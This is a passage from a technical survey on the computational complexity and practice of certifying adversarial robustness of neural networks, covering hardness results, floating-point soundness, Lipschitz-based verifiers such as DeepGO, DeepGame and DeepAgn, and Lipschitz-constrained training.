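
The 2026 preprint does this with a network built from a logical formula. The formula consists of k clauses of three terms each, such as "a or not b or c", and deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all is NP-complete. Each variable a has an input zₐ. The network gives the term "a" the value 2zₐ − 1 and the term "not a" the value 1 − 2zₐ, both clipped to between 0 and 1. The value of a clause is the sum of its terms' values, capped at 1, and the output M is the sum of the clause values.

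If every input is 0 or 1, M is the number of satisfied clauses. For any other inputs, M is at most the number of clauses satisfied after rounding each input to 0 or 1. For example, if zₐ = 0.7, "a" has the value 0.4 and "not a" has the value 0, so rounding zₐ up to 1 cannot decrease M.

To turn this into a robust loss, let the ball be the cube of all inputs with coordinates between 0 and 1, centred at (½, …, ½), and let the score be k − ½ − M with the label +1. The score at the centre is k − ½, which is positive. The worst-case score is −½ if some assignment satisfies all clauses, and at least ½ otherwise. So the gap condition holds with γ = ½, and certification is co-NP-complete even when there are no ties.

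Harder questions arise when "there exists" and "for all" alternate. A backdoor trigger is a patch of pixel values that forces the network to output a chosen class whatever the rest of the image contains. A trigger exists if there exists a patch such that, for all images, the network outputs that class. The preprint proves that deciding this is complete for the second level of the complexity hierarchy if the patch uses values from a finite list. In that case, no polynomial number of robustness checks can settle the question unless the hierarchy collapses to a low level, which most theorists doubt. If the patch may use any real values, the proof fails because an attacker can set zₐ = ½, which gives both "a" and "not a" the value 0. Whether that version is equally hard is an open problem.

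### Networks with uncertain weights

All of this assumes that the weights are fixed, but memory faults can flip bits in stored weights, and analog hardware reproduces every weight only approximately. If a weight can be anywhere in an interval, the formula contains a product of two unknowns, the weight and the value it multiplies, so it is no longer a formula of real addition.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* studies whether some choice of weights within their intervals, together with some allowed input, produces an unsafe output. This problem is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems that reduce to whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. ∃ℝ contains NP, and most theorists believe it is larger. The result holds even for networks without activation functions, in which every unit outputs a weighted sum. With fixed weights,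 such a network is a linear function, and certifying it takes only polynomial time.

In the proof, weights represent the unknowns of a system of equations. If the input is always 1, an edge with weight p produces the value p, and a second edge with weight q turns it into pq. Requiring an output of 1 then gives the equation pq = 1. Sums of unknowns are also easy to express, and these two kinds of equations are enough to encode any system in the class. The problem remains ∃ℝ-complete even if the width of the intervals shrinks like any fixed power of 1/P, where P is the number of weights.

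For ReLU networks, certifying that every allowed choice of weights is safe is complete for the complementary class, ∀ℝ. Uncertain weights make both questions harder, but Tarski's procedure still decides them. Many verifiers encode a network with fixed weights as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. No such encoding of polynomial size exists for uncertain weights unless ∃ℝ equals NP.

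The proof requires some stored weights to appear on two edges, as in convolutional layers, which reuse the same weights across an image. The complexity is open both when every edge has an independent weight and when only one weight is uncertain.

### Sigmoid and tanh networks

The sigmoid σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and tanh contain exponentials, which Tarski's procedure does not cover. Tarski asked whether real arithmetic remains decidable when statements may also use the exponential function, and the question has been open since the 1950s.

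*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that verification queries for a class of neural networks are decidable if and only if real arithmetic with exponentials is decidable. A verification query is the question of whether some input and the resulting output satisfy a given list of linear conditions. The networks' units may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh or a less common function called NLReLU, which is ln(1 + ReLU(t)).

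In one direction, a query is simple to translate into a statement of real arithmetic with exponentials. Every equation s = σ(t) becomes (eᵗ + 1)·s = eᵗ, and the other functions translate similarly.

The converse has to recover exponentials and products of unknowns from queries that contain neither. The key is an identity for numbers x between 0 and 1:

ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x).

At x = 0.5 the right-hand side is 0 − 1.099 + 0.405 = −0.693 to three decimals, which agrees with ln 0.5. A query can express σ⁻¹(x) as an unknown a with σ(a) = x, and NLReLU supplies the last term. Logarithms then give products, because for positive numbers c = ab exactly when ln c = ln a + ln b. By a theorem of Macintyre and Wilkie, it is enough to decide "there exists" statements about the function exp(1/(1 + x²)), which these tools can express.

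Isac and colleagues' proof of the converse uses NLReLU, and they leave a proof without it to future work. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, they have proved only that a procedure for deciding real arithmetic with exponentials would be enough to answer their queries. These queries can also range over all real inputs, whereas the robust loss involves only inputs in a bounded ball. The theorem therefore does not prove that computing the robust loss is as hard as solving Tarski's problem.

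The only difficulty in computing the robust loss comes from ties, where the worst-case score is exactly zero. The slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4 and that of tanh at most 1, so a program can compute a valid Lipschitz constant from the weights and run the refinement algorithm. It is an open question whether a program can always recognise a tie.

Ivanov and colleagues base their result for several hidden layers on Schanuel's conjecture, which states, roughly, that exponentials satisfy no polynomial equations except those that follow from rules such as eᵃ⁺ᵇ = eᵃeᵇ. Suppose a network ignores its input and outputs σ(σ(1)) − q for some fraction q. There is a tie only if q equals σ(σ(1)), which is about 0.67504. Computing σ(σ(1)) to five decimal places is enough to rule out a tie for q = 0.675. The conjecture implies that σ(σ(1)) is irrational, so no fraction q can produce a tie.

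With one hidden layer, a change of variable removes the exponentials. If u = e⁻ᶻ, then σ(z) = 1/(1 + u) and σ(2z) = 1/(1 + u²). The inequality σ(2z) > σ(z) becomes u² < u, which Tarski's procedure can handle. Ivanov and colleagues apply this substitution to every input. The remaining constants must be rational, including the exponentials of the biases and of the endpoints of the input intervals, where each endpoint is first divided by a common denominator of the weights.

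The condition on the intervals excludes every ball considered here. If x and ρ are rational and ρ is positive, at least one end of each interval is a non-zero rational number, whose exponential is irrational. Ivanov and colleagues call their assumption on the weights mild because slightly different weights satisfy it, but a slight change to the weights can also break a tie.

For balls in the maximum norm, a standard argument not used in their paper makes the condition unnecessary. If all weights, biases and interval ends are rational, the remaining constants are all powers of a single number t = e^(1/D), for some whole number D. The program treats t as an unknown coefficient and eliminates all other variables by Tarski's method. This leaves finitely many comparisons of the form p(t) > 0 or p(t) = 0, where p is a polynomial with integer coefficients.

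Hermite proved in 1873 that e is not a root of any non-zero polynomial with whole-number coefficients, and it follows that t isn't either. Each of these polynomials is therefore either zero everywhere or non-zero at t, and in the second case a close enough approximation of t gives the polynomial's sign. So the exact loss of a sigmoid network with one hidden layer is computable, even when there are ties. The argument does not extend to a second layer, because its exponentials contain the outputs of the first layer and the change of variable no longer produces polynomials.

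### Finite-precision arithmetic

A deployed network computes with floating-point numbers, so every ball contains finitely many inputs and the loss is computable for any activation function. Checking every input is practical for a function of a single 32-bit number, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. For a function of two such numbers, checking every pair at a billion pairs per second would take more than 500 years.

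Finite precision can also raise the complexity of verification. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* reports a 2026 result by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verifying networks with fixed-point or floating-point arithmetic is PSPACE-complete if the specification may refer to individual bits of the numbers. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. It includes NP and co-NP, and most theorists believe that it is larger than both. The robust loss in a standard 32-bit format doesn't require such specifications. If the network always performs its operations in the same order, one run on a mislabelled point is enough to prove that the loss is 1, so certification stays in co-NP.

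Proofs about the real-valued formula may not apply to the deployed network, because floating-point results depend on the precision and on the order of operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0, because the format can't represent 2²⁴ + 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, or if the subtraction comes first, the result is 1.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) study verifiers that compute an upper and a lower bound for every value in the network. These bounds are valid for the deployed network if it always uses the same order of operations and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding. But parallel hardware often changes the order from run to run. They prove that a verifier that follows only one order can then miss possible outputs, even if its bounds are correct for the real-valued network. Adding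 the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the lowest possible sum, and they suspect that finding an order that does is NP-hard.

They tested ten configurations of existing verifiers on the first 100 test images of MNIST. The networks were versions of a digit classifier that they had modified to behave differently depending on arithmetic precision or the order of additions. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. A verifier passed if it certified none of the 100 images as robust.

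| Type of modification | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest to detect | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder to detect | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest to detect | 0 of 10 |

The hardest version didn't fail in any of the eight computing environments that Szász and colleagues tried, so the failures in the last row concern orders that are possible but they didn't observe. The experiment shows that an attacker can exploit the gap between the formula and the deployed network, but it doesn't measure how often the gap affects ordinary networks.

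Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on ordinary networks in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. They translated networks from a verification competition into C code with 32-bit arithmetic and reran the known counterexamples to their safety properties. For 206 of 208 violated properties, at least one counterexample still worked. This suggests that rounding rarely removes an error, but they couldn't use the same test to check how often rounding introduces one into a network that is safe over the real numbers.

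Simple mathematical properties can also fail in 32-bit arithmetic. The activation function SoftSign, t/(1 + |t|), always increases over the real numbers, but its computed value falls from 0.9375 at t = 15 to about 0.93749994 at t = 15.00000286. Manino and colleagues tested 57 properties of common activation functions, such as bounds and monotonicity, and found that only 44 hold in 32-bit arithmetic.

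Another option is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues built a benchmark of 912 such tasks with known answers, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They ran eight general software verifiers on it, allowing 15 minutes of processor time per task. On average, the verifiers answered 11% of the tasks correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no verdict on the rest.

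A proof over the real numbers can also hold for the deployed network if it leaves a margin for rounding error. If rounding changes the score by at most η at every point of the ball, a worst-case score above η in real arithmetic guarantees that the deployed network's loss is also 0. Calculating η requires the number format and the possible orders of operations. ONNX, a widely used file format for exchanging networks, doesn't specify the order.

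## Lipschitz-based verification of neural networks

Methods that analyse a network's formula slow down as the network gains units. The running time of a Lipschitz search depends mainly on how many input coordinates the attacker can change, so from 2018 several groups tried such searches on networks too large for formula-based tools. These searches also need a Lipschitz constant L for the trained network, and finding one turns out to be the harder part.

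### DeepGO: one search inside another

DeepGO, Ruan and colleagues' tool based on the sawtooth bound, handles several coordinates by nesting one-dimensional searches. To minimise a score over two pixels, it searches over the first pixel and, for each value it tries, runs a second search to find the lowest score over the second pixel. The outer search can use the same L, because minimising over one coordinate never makes a function steeper in the others. Errors add up, so two nested searches, each with a tolerance of 0.01, give the minimum to within 0.02. The number of evaluations multiplies with each level, so if each search takes 10 evaluations, eight nested searches take 100 million.

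For classification, DeepGO computes the largest amount by which another class's confidence exceeds that of the original class. According to the paper's main theorem, the network is safe if and only if this amount is at most zero, with an error of up to 2ε for a search tolerance of ε. DeepGO is therefore a tolerant test, and its answer can be wrong when the amount is close to zero.

The first experiments used six networks with two inputs and between 100 and 1,000 neurons. DeepGO took between 0.4 and 15.1 seconds on a laptop. Reluplex, which analyses the formula of a ReLU network, took about 2 and 14 minutes on the two smallest networks and timed out on the other four. The Reluplex times come from another paper, which used a more powerful computer.

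The second set of experiments used seven convolutional networks with 5 to 19 layers, trained on MNIST images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. The attacker could set eight chosen pixels to any values but could not change the other 188. For one image of a zero, the network's confidence in "0" never fell below 74.36%, up to the tolerance of 5 percentage points. The label could not change because no other class could reach 50%. For an image of a nine, another network's confidence in the correct label fell to 1.8%. None of the seven networks was safe on all the images and pixel groups tested.

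### DeepGame: a grid over the whole image

In *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) approximate the distance from x to the nearest adversarial example by placing a grid with spacing τ over the ball and measuring the distance D to the nearest adversarial grid point. Their Theorem 1 states that the true distance lies between D − d/2 and D, where d is the diameter of a grid cell. In the maximum norm, d equals τ, so the error is at most τ/2. In the Euclidean norm, d is τ√n, so the error can reach 14τ for a 784-pixel MNIST image.

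The theorem requires that, at every grid point, the winning class lead each other class by at least d/2 times the sum of the two classes' Lipschitz constants. This condition almost rules out the adversarial examples whose distance the theorem is meant to approximate. If the label changes anywhere in the ball, two classes tie at some point within d/2 of a grid point. The lead at that grid point must fall to zero over this distance, which the Lipschitz constants allow only if the lead is no larger than the required minimum. An adversarial example can therefore exist only if the lead there equals the required minimum exactly. In every other case the condition proves that the loss is 0, so the theorem is more useful as a certificate than as an approximation of the distance.

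The grid is far too large to check point by point, so the tool, DeepGame, treats the search as a game. One player chooses a group of pixels, and the other changes a single pixel in that group by τ. When the players cooperate, the best play leads to the nearest adversarial grid point. Random sampling of promising moves finds adversarial examples, which give upper bounds on the distance to that point. A* search gives lower bounds by exploring positions in order of their distance from x plus the further distance over which the lead at that position rules out a change of label.

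Wu and colleagues estimate that the game tree for a small image has roughly 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, positions. For one MNIST image of a four, the tool found an adversarial example at a Euclidean distance of 2.84 and reported that none exists within 0.012. Each step of the lower-bound search took minutes at first and later took hours. The loss at this image remained undecided for any radius between 0.012 and 2.84.

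Finding wrong labels was much easier. On a network that had won a competition for recognising traffic lights, the tool changed the label by altering an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 input numbers. This kind of result doesn't depend on L, because running the network once on the altered image confirms that the label changed.

### L0-TRE: any change to a few pixels

Ruan and colleagues' tool, L0-TRE, runs a grid search over every set of t pixels to find the altered image for which the network has the lowest confidence in the original class. If the network still gives that image its original label, the tool reports that no change to t pixels can alter the label.

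This conclusion doesn't follow, partly because the check neither uses L nor requires a margin, so it doesn't account for what happens between grid points.

The other problem remains even if the attacker can use only grid values. With three or more classes, the image with the lowest confidence in the original class may keep its label while another image loses it. Suppose one altered image has confidences of 40%, 30% and 30%, and another has 45%, 50% and 5%, with the original class listed first. The tool checks only the first image, which keeps its label, and not the second, which is misclassified. The tool would avoid both problems if it recorded the original class's smallest lead over any other class and required that lead to exceed the possible drop between grid points.

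L0-TRE is fast for small t because a graphics processor can evaluate many altered images at once. For t = 1, it took less than 0.1 seconds per image on a network for 14 × 14 images, and the experiments on 5,300 such images went up to t = 3. A 14 × 14 image has 1,235,780 sets of three pixels, so testing ten values per pixel would require running the network about 1.2 billion times per image.

All three tools prove a loss of 1 by finding a wrong label, but they differ in what they offer for a loss of 0:

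| Tool | Attacks searched in the experiments | Evidence for a loss of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGO | any values for 2 inputs or 8 chosen pixels | a proof, if L is valid and the lower bound on the lead is positive |
| DeepGame | changes to any pixels within a ball | a proof, if L is valid and every grid point has the correct label and a large enough lead |
| L0-TRE | any values for up to 3 pixels | no proof without the corrected check |

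DeepGO comes closest to computing the exact loss. Given a valid Lipschitz constant L and a tolerance that keeps shrinking, its search decides every case except ties, but it covers only attacks on the chosen pixels.

### How large a lead the correct class needs

Published certificates for multi-class classifiers use different constants because "the Lipschitz constant of the network" can mean different things. It is safer to derive the required margin from the differences between class scores, as Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) do in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*.

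Let zᵧ be the score of the correct class and zᵢ the score of another class, and let Lᵢ be a Lipschitz constant of the difference zᵧ − zᵢ. Moving x by a distance of r lowers this difference by at most Lᵢr. Class i therefore cannot overtake the correct class within a distance of less than

(zᵧ(x) − zᵢ(x)) / Lᵢ.

The smallest of these distances over all other classes is a certified radius for x. The class with the second-highest score doesn't always determine this radius. If the correct class leads one class by 1 with Lᵢ = 4, and another by 1.5 with Lᵢ = 10, the distances are 0.25 and 0.15, so the lower-scoring class determines the radius, which is 0.15.

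If only a constant K for the scores is available, its definition determines the bound on Lᵢ:

- If each score separately changes by at most K times the distance, Lᵢ is at most 2K.
- If the whole list of scores moves by a Euclidean distance of at most K times the input distance, Lᵢ is at most √2·K. The difference zᵧ − zᵢ is the dot product of the scores with a vector that has entries 1 and −1, whose length is √2.

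Mixing the two conventions can produce a false certificate. Take the scores z and −z at the point z = 0.5, where the lead is 1. Each score has K = 1, so the correct certified radius is 1/2, and the classes tie at z = 0. Using √2 with the same K would give a radius of about 0.71.

### Computing L from the weights

A network applies its layers one after another, so the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the constant is the norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. ReLU has slope 0 or 1, so its constant is 1 and it doesn't change the product. A program can therefore quickly compute a valid L for any ReLU network, and a valid L is enough for the refinement algorithm to work.

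Ruan and colleagues give ½‖W‖ as a Lipschitz constant for a sigmoid layer. This is valid but twice as large as necessary, since the slope of the sigmoid is at most ¼. Their formula for the softmax function, which turns scores into confidences, can be too small to be a valid bound because it uses the layer's inputs where the derivative contains its outputs. With two classes and inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, for example, the formula gives 0.11, but the true slope at equal inputs is 0.25.

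The product bound is valid but often much too large. Consider the network

f(z) = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|.

The network's smallest Lipschitz constant is 1. Each of its two layers has a Euclidean norm of √2, so the product of the norms gives a bound of 2. These overestimates multiply with depth, so ten layers that each overestimate by a factor of 2 give a bound 1,024 times too large. In a grid search over eight pixels, a bound that is twice too large multiplies the number of points by about 256.

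Fazlyab and colleagues improve the bound by splitting each activation function into a linear part and a remainder. For ReLU the split is

ReLU(t) = t/2 + |t|/2.

In a network with one hidden layer, weights W into that layer and weights G out of it, the linear parts combine into a single matrix ½GW. The remainder |t|/2 has a slope of at most ½ in size. This gives the bound

L ≤ ½‖GW‖ + ½‖G‖·‖W‖,

which never exceeds the product ‖G‖·‖W‖. For |z|, the two entries in GW cancel, so the bound is 0 + ½ · 2 = 1, which is exact. For ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), which equals z, the entries add up instead and the bound remains 2, although the true constant is again 1. A bound that uses only the range of each unit's slope cannot do better here. It has to allow for both units being active at once, which never happens.

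Semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices, can give tighter bounds by treating all units together. Fazlyab and colleagues report that such methods work only on small networks, and that their own method, LipLT, is less accurate but works on much larger ones.

Finding the smallest valid L is harder than finding an upper bound on it. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output is linear within any region where the set of active units stays the same, and its slope there is a sum of one vector for each active unit. If the units' weight vectors are linearly independent, every combination of active units occurs somewhere, so finding the smallest L means choosing the subset of vectors with the longest sum. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. A program can still compute it in finite time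 by trying every combination, but a search for the robust loss requires only an upper bound.

A local constant, which only has to hold inside the ball, can be much smaller than a global one. For example, the function z + ReLU(10z − 10) has a global constant of 11. On the ball from −0.5 to 0.5, the input of the ReLU unit lies between −15 and −5, so the unit is inactive and the local constant is 1. A program can detect this by computing the range of each unit's input, but it has to repeat the calculation for every ball. Fazlyab and colleagues question whether local constants have any advantage over methods that bound the outputs directly.

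### Estimating L from observed slopes

*Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) extends the nested search to networks whose weights are unknown. Its tool, DeepAgn, needs only the network's confidences. It also works on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time. DeepAgn estimates L the same way DeepGO does, by multiplying the largest observed slope by a factor η greater than 1.

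A simple parabola shows how the search can stop while this estimate is still too low. Let the score on the interval from 0 to 1 be

f(z) = 0.5 + 0.08z − 4z(1 − z),

with η = 2 and a tolerance of 0.05. Suppose the search starts at the two ends, where the scores are 0.5 and 0.58. The observed slope is 0.08, so the estimate of L is 0.16. The sawtooth bound then puts the minimum at 0.46 or higher. Since this is within 0.05 of the best score found, the search stops and certifies a positive minimum. The true minimum is about −0.46, near the middle of the interval.

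Both papers argue that the estimate eventually exceeds the true constant, but this can fail too, because the evaluated points need not fill the interval. The sawtooth method evaluates points only where its lower bound is below the best score so far. Let f(z) = 0.1 + z, except for a dip to −0.5 between 0.4 and 0.9, and let η = 1.5. The search evaluates the two ends, then z = 1/6 and z = 11/36, and every later point lies between 0 and 1/6. All the observed slopes are 1, so the estimate stays at 1.5. The lower bound between 11/36 and 1 is then about 0.23, which is above the best score of 0.1, so the search never returns to that region. However long it runs, it misses the dip and converges to a minimum of 0.1.

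Zhang and colleagues ran DeepAgn on a trained network with different fixed values of the Lipschitz constant L. It reported a false safe radius when L was 0.1. When L was 1 or more, it reported the correct radius but needed more iterations as L grew. The user can't tell from the output whether the reported radius is correct.

DeepAgn's results on recurrent networks are therefore estimates unless someone supplies a valid Lipschitz constant L. For one network that reads MNIST images in seven steps, DeepAgn reported an average safe radius of 0.52. POPQORN, which derives bounds from the weights, gave 0.02, and an attack found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.84. DeepAgn's figure is plausible because it lies between the other two, but this doesn't prove that the radius is safe. In another test, DeepAgn perturbed a handful of the 8,000 values in a one-second audio recording and reported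 a safe radius of 0.1591. In the image tests, its running time grew exponentially with the number of perturbed pixels.

### Networks with a small L by design

If the trainer keeps L small, the one-evaluation certificate may be enough, and the search becomes unnecessary.

One approach builds the network from layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so that the product bound is also at most 1. Fazlyab and colleagues describe a family of such layers from earlier work. For ReLU, the layer computes

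h(x) = x − WᵀT·ReLU(Wx),

where T is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, chosen large or small enough to suit W. With a single input, W is a number w and T a number t, and the condition for a constant of 1 is tw² ≤ 2. The slope of the layer is 1 where the unit is inactive and 1 − tw² where it is active, so it always lies between −1 and 1. With w = 1 and t = 2, the layer computes −|x|.

Limiting the Lipschitz constant of every layer to 1 can make the whole network too insensitive to its input. If the true constant of each layer is 0.8, for example, twenty layers have a combined constant of at most 0.012. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore add a scaling factor to each layer, which allows its constant to exceed 1, and bound the constant of the whole network with LipLT.

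Their training method also directly rewards a large certified radius. The usual training objectives enlarge the lead of the correct class, but multiplying all scores by 100 also does this without moving the boundary between the classes. Dividing the lead by Lᵢ cancels this scaling. Because the certified radius is the smallest of several quotients, it has kinks that complicate training, so the method replaces it with a smooth lower bound. For ten classes, this bound differs from the radius by at most ln 9 divided by a chosen sharpness, or about 0.022 for a sharpness of 100. The method applies this term only to examples that the network already labels correctly. Fazlyab and colleagues report results competitive with earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet photo collection.

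Studies of such networks usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. This is a lower bound on the accuracy under the worst attack, since some uncertified inputs may also be robust. A radius is hard to interpret unless the norm is also given. For example, a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 8/255 moves the image by a Euclidean distance of about 1.74. A Euclidean radius of 36/255, common in tests on CIFAR-10, is about 8% of that distance.

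Randomised smoothing, another widely used certification method, also relies on a known Lipschitz constant. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and outputs the class the network chooses most often. With two classes, let p be the probability of the more common class, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, has Euclidean Lipschitz constant 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The certified radius is therefore σ·Φ⁻¹(p), which is about 0.64 for σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9.

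This constant holds for any network, however steep. But a program can usually only estimate p by sampling, so the certificate has a small probability of being wrong. The certificate also applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and the two may label inputs differently. A 1-Lipschitz network avoids both problems, but its designer has to restrict the weights.

### The cost of a small L

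A small L by itself doesn't limit which inputs a classifier can label correctly, because rescaling the scores changes L but not the labels. Any loss of accuracy must therefore come from how the network keeps L small, the training objective, or the size of the model.

ReLU networks lose expressive power when the product bound has to be small. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and both weight norms at most 1 can compute ½|z| but not |z|, even though |z| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Anil and colleagues address this by replacing ReLU with an activation that sorts its inputs. A first layer of norm 1 can output z/√2 and −z/√2, which the activation sorts into |z|/√2 and −|z|/√2, and an output layer of norm 1 can combine these into |z|.

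The training objective can also reduce accuracy. Suppose L = 1 and two examples with opposite labels are 0.2 apart. A score function that separates them with equal margins can reach only 0.1 on one and −0.1 on the other. The cross-entropy loss, a standard training objective, is then about 0.644 for each, compared with 0.693 for a score of zero. Labelling them correctly therefore reduces the loss only slightly, and training may favour easier examples. If the objective multiplies the scores by 100 first, the loss falls to about 0.00005. Changing this multiplier can therefore shift the balance between accuracy and certified radius without changing L.

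The experiments with L0-TRE suggest that more accurate networks can be less robust in ordinary training too. Ruan and colleagues compared seven MNIST networks and found that two were more robust to pixel changes than two others with higher test accuracy. Seven networks with different architectures are too few to separate the effect of accuracy from that of architecture.

The strongest theoretical evidence concerns model size. Bubeck and Sellke proved a "universal law of robustness" in 2021. Suppose a model with p adjustable parameters fits n noisy training examples with d coordinates each, more closely than the noise would justify. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is then at least

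√(nd/p).

The theorem assumes inputs of length about 1, weights of limited size and a distribution that is spread out in a suitable sense, such as the uniform distribution on a sphere. Fitting n examples normally takes about n parameters, but L is then at least of order √d, and keeping L constant takes about nd parameters. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, nd is about 47 million. With a hundredth as many parameters, the formula gives an L of order 10. These figures are only a guide, because real images don't fill all 784 dimensions and so don't directly satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

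The law allows robust networks to be accurate on new inputs. It applies to models that fit the noise in their training labels, so a model can avoid the bound by leaving some mislabelled examples unfitted. The law also allows large models to have a small L. For well-separated classes, the earlier score based on distances to the nearest examples has L = 1 and labels every training example correctly. Computing it requires storing all n examples with their d coordinates, which takes nd numbers, the same count as in the law.

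## Comparing a hypothesis with an unknown target

Verification methods for neural networks compare the hypothesis with one label, the training example's y. The exact-in-the-ball loss compares the hypothesis with the target at every point of the ball. Gourdeau and colleagues had this loss in mind in 2019 when they suggested Lipschitz continuity or a large margin for both the hypothesis and the target. If the target's boundary runs through the ball, these properties are usually not enough to confirm that a correct hypothesis is correct.

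### A score for disagreement

The following construction is a direct calculation, not a published result. Let f be the score function of the hypothesis h, and let g be a score function of the target c. Define the disagreement score

Δ(z) = max( min(f(z), −g(z)), min(−f(z), g(z)) ).

If f(z) and g(z) have opposite signs, Δ(z) is the smaller of |f(z)| and |g(z)|. If they have the same sign, Δ(z) is the negative of that number. For example, scores of 3 and −5 give Δ(z) = 3, and scores of 3 and 5 give Δ(z) = −3. If either score is zero, Δ(z) is also zero.

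The larger of the Lipschitz constants of f and g is also a Lipschitz constant for Δ, because the minimum or maximum of two functions is never steeper than the steeper of the two. An algorithm that can evaluate both scores can therefore run the refinement algorithm on Δ. Let M be the largest value of Δ on the ball. The loss is 1 if M is positive, because the hypothesis and target then disagree somewhere on the ball, and 0 if M is negative.

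But M can be negative only if the target is constant on the ball. If the boundary crosses the ball, g is zero at some point there, so M is at least zero. If the hypothesis also agrees with the target everywhere on the ball, Δ is never positive, so M is exactly zero. Ties can be rare under the constant-in-the-ball loss, but here every such ball produces one.

Suppose the hypothesis f and the target g satisfy f(z) = g(z) = z on the ball from −0.1 to 0.1. Then Δ(z) = −|z|, which has a maximum of 0 at z = 0. The algorithm can confirm a loss of 0 only if Δ is below −Lτ at every net point, where τ is the net radius. Some net point always lies within τ of 0 and has Δ ≥ −Lτ, so refining the net never confirms that f and g agree. Refinement can still confirm that they disagree. If f(z) = z − 0.01, the algorithm halts after four halvings, when it evaluates z = 0.00625, where the target outputs +1 and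 the hypothesis outputs −1.

The usual gap condition doesn't help, because it would require M to be at least γ or at most −γ. This requirement excludes the target itself as a hypothesis on every ball that its boundary crosses.

### Unknown formula or hard computation

If the algorithm has formulas for both functions, it can often settle the tie. Suppose both are halfspaces with rational weights and the ball uses the maximum norm. Linear programming finds the largest value of f on the part of the ball where g ≤ 0, and of g on the part where f ≤ 0. The loss is 1 if either value is positive and 0 otherwise. For a Euclidean ball, *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* writes the same loss as a statement of real arithmetic, which Tarski's procedure can decide.

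A learner has no formula for the target. Suppose it could query the target's score g, which is more than a membership query provides, and knew that L = 2 is a valid Lipschitz constant for g. Let the hypothesis's score be f(z) = z, and let every query return g(z) = z. If −0.01 is the largest negative number the learner has queried, g may still rise from −0.01 at that point to 0.005 at z = −0.0025 and fall back to 0 at z = 0. The target would then output +1 between −0.005 and 0, where the hypothesis outputs −1. More queries shorten the interval where this can happen but never eliminate it.

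### Balls that the boundary does not cross

The problem disappears if the target is constant on the ball around x. Then c(z) = y for every point z in the ball, so the exact-in-the-ball and constant-in-the-ball losses are equal. The learner needs no membership queries, and all the methods for the constant-in-the-ball loss apply. In the number line example with the target's boundary at 0 and x = 0.3, the two losses are equal for ρ = 0.2 but can differ for ρ = 0.5.

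This assumption concerns the target's boundary, and it can fail even when the classes are far apart in the data. Suppose that the data are at −1 and 1, that ρ = 0.5, and that the target outputs +1 from 0.9 upwards. The classes are then 4ρ apart, and a hypothesis with threshold 0 has a constant-in-the-ball loss of 0 at both points. But its exact-in-the-ball loss at the point 1 is 1, because the attacker can move to 0.6, where the target outputs −1 and the hypothesis outputs +1.

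If the learner knew g(x), the target's score at x, it could check the assumption with the one-evaluation certificate, since |g(x)| > Lρ implies that the target is constant on the ball. Training labels give only the sign of g(x), so the assumption usually has to come from knowledge of the subject.

The assumption is very restrictive for some data. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that if the balls around the data points form one connected region, only a constant target satisfies the assumption. The target must give overlapping balls the same label, so all the balls in an overlapping chain share one label. If a set of handwritten digits contains a series of images in which a three gradually becomes an eight, and the balls around successive images overlap, the assumption would force the three and the eight to have the same label.

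The two losses can still be nearly equal if the assumption fails only on rare inputs. They can differ only at inputs whose perturbation ball crosses the target's decision boundary, so the two robust risks differ by at most the probability of such an input. On uniformly random strings with one bit flip allowed, this probability is 21/2²⁰, or about 0.00002, for a monotone conjunction of 20 bits, but it is 1 for a parity function.

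The journal version by Gourdeau and colleagues gives a decision list as an intermediate case. A decision list checks conditions in order and outputs the label attached to the first one that holds. Suppose the list outputs −1 if bit i is 1, and otherwise outputs +1 if bit j is 1. Whenever bit j is 1, flipping bit i changes the label. Under the uniform distribution, bit j is 1 on half of all inputs, so a single flip can change the target's label on at least half of them, however long the rest of the list is.

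### Classes whose members differ visibly

Agreement can also be confirmed near a boundary if the class contains no target that differs only slightly from the hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis and the target either agree throughout the ball or have M ≥ γ. If they disagree anywhere in the ball, every net of radius below γ/L contains a point they label differently, so finitely many membership queries determine the loss. Unlike the usual gap condition, this assumption allows the hypothesis to equal the target.

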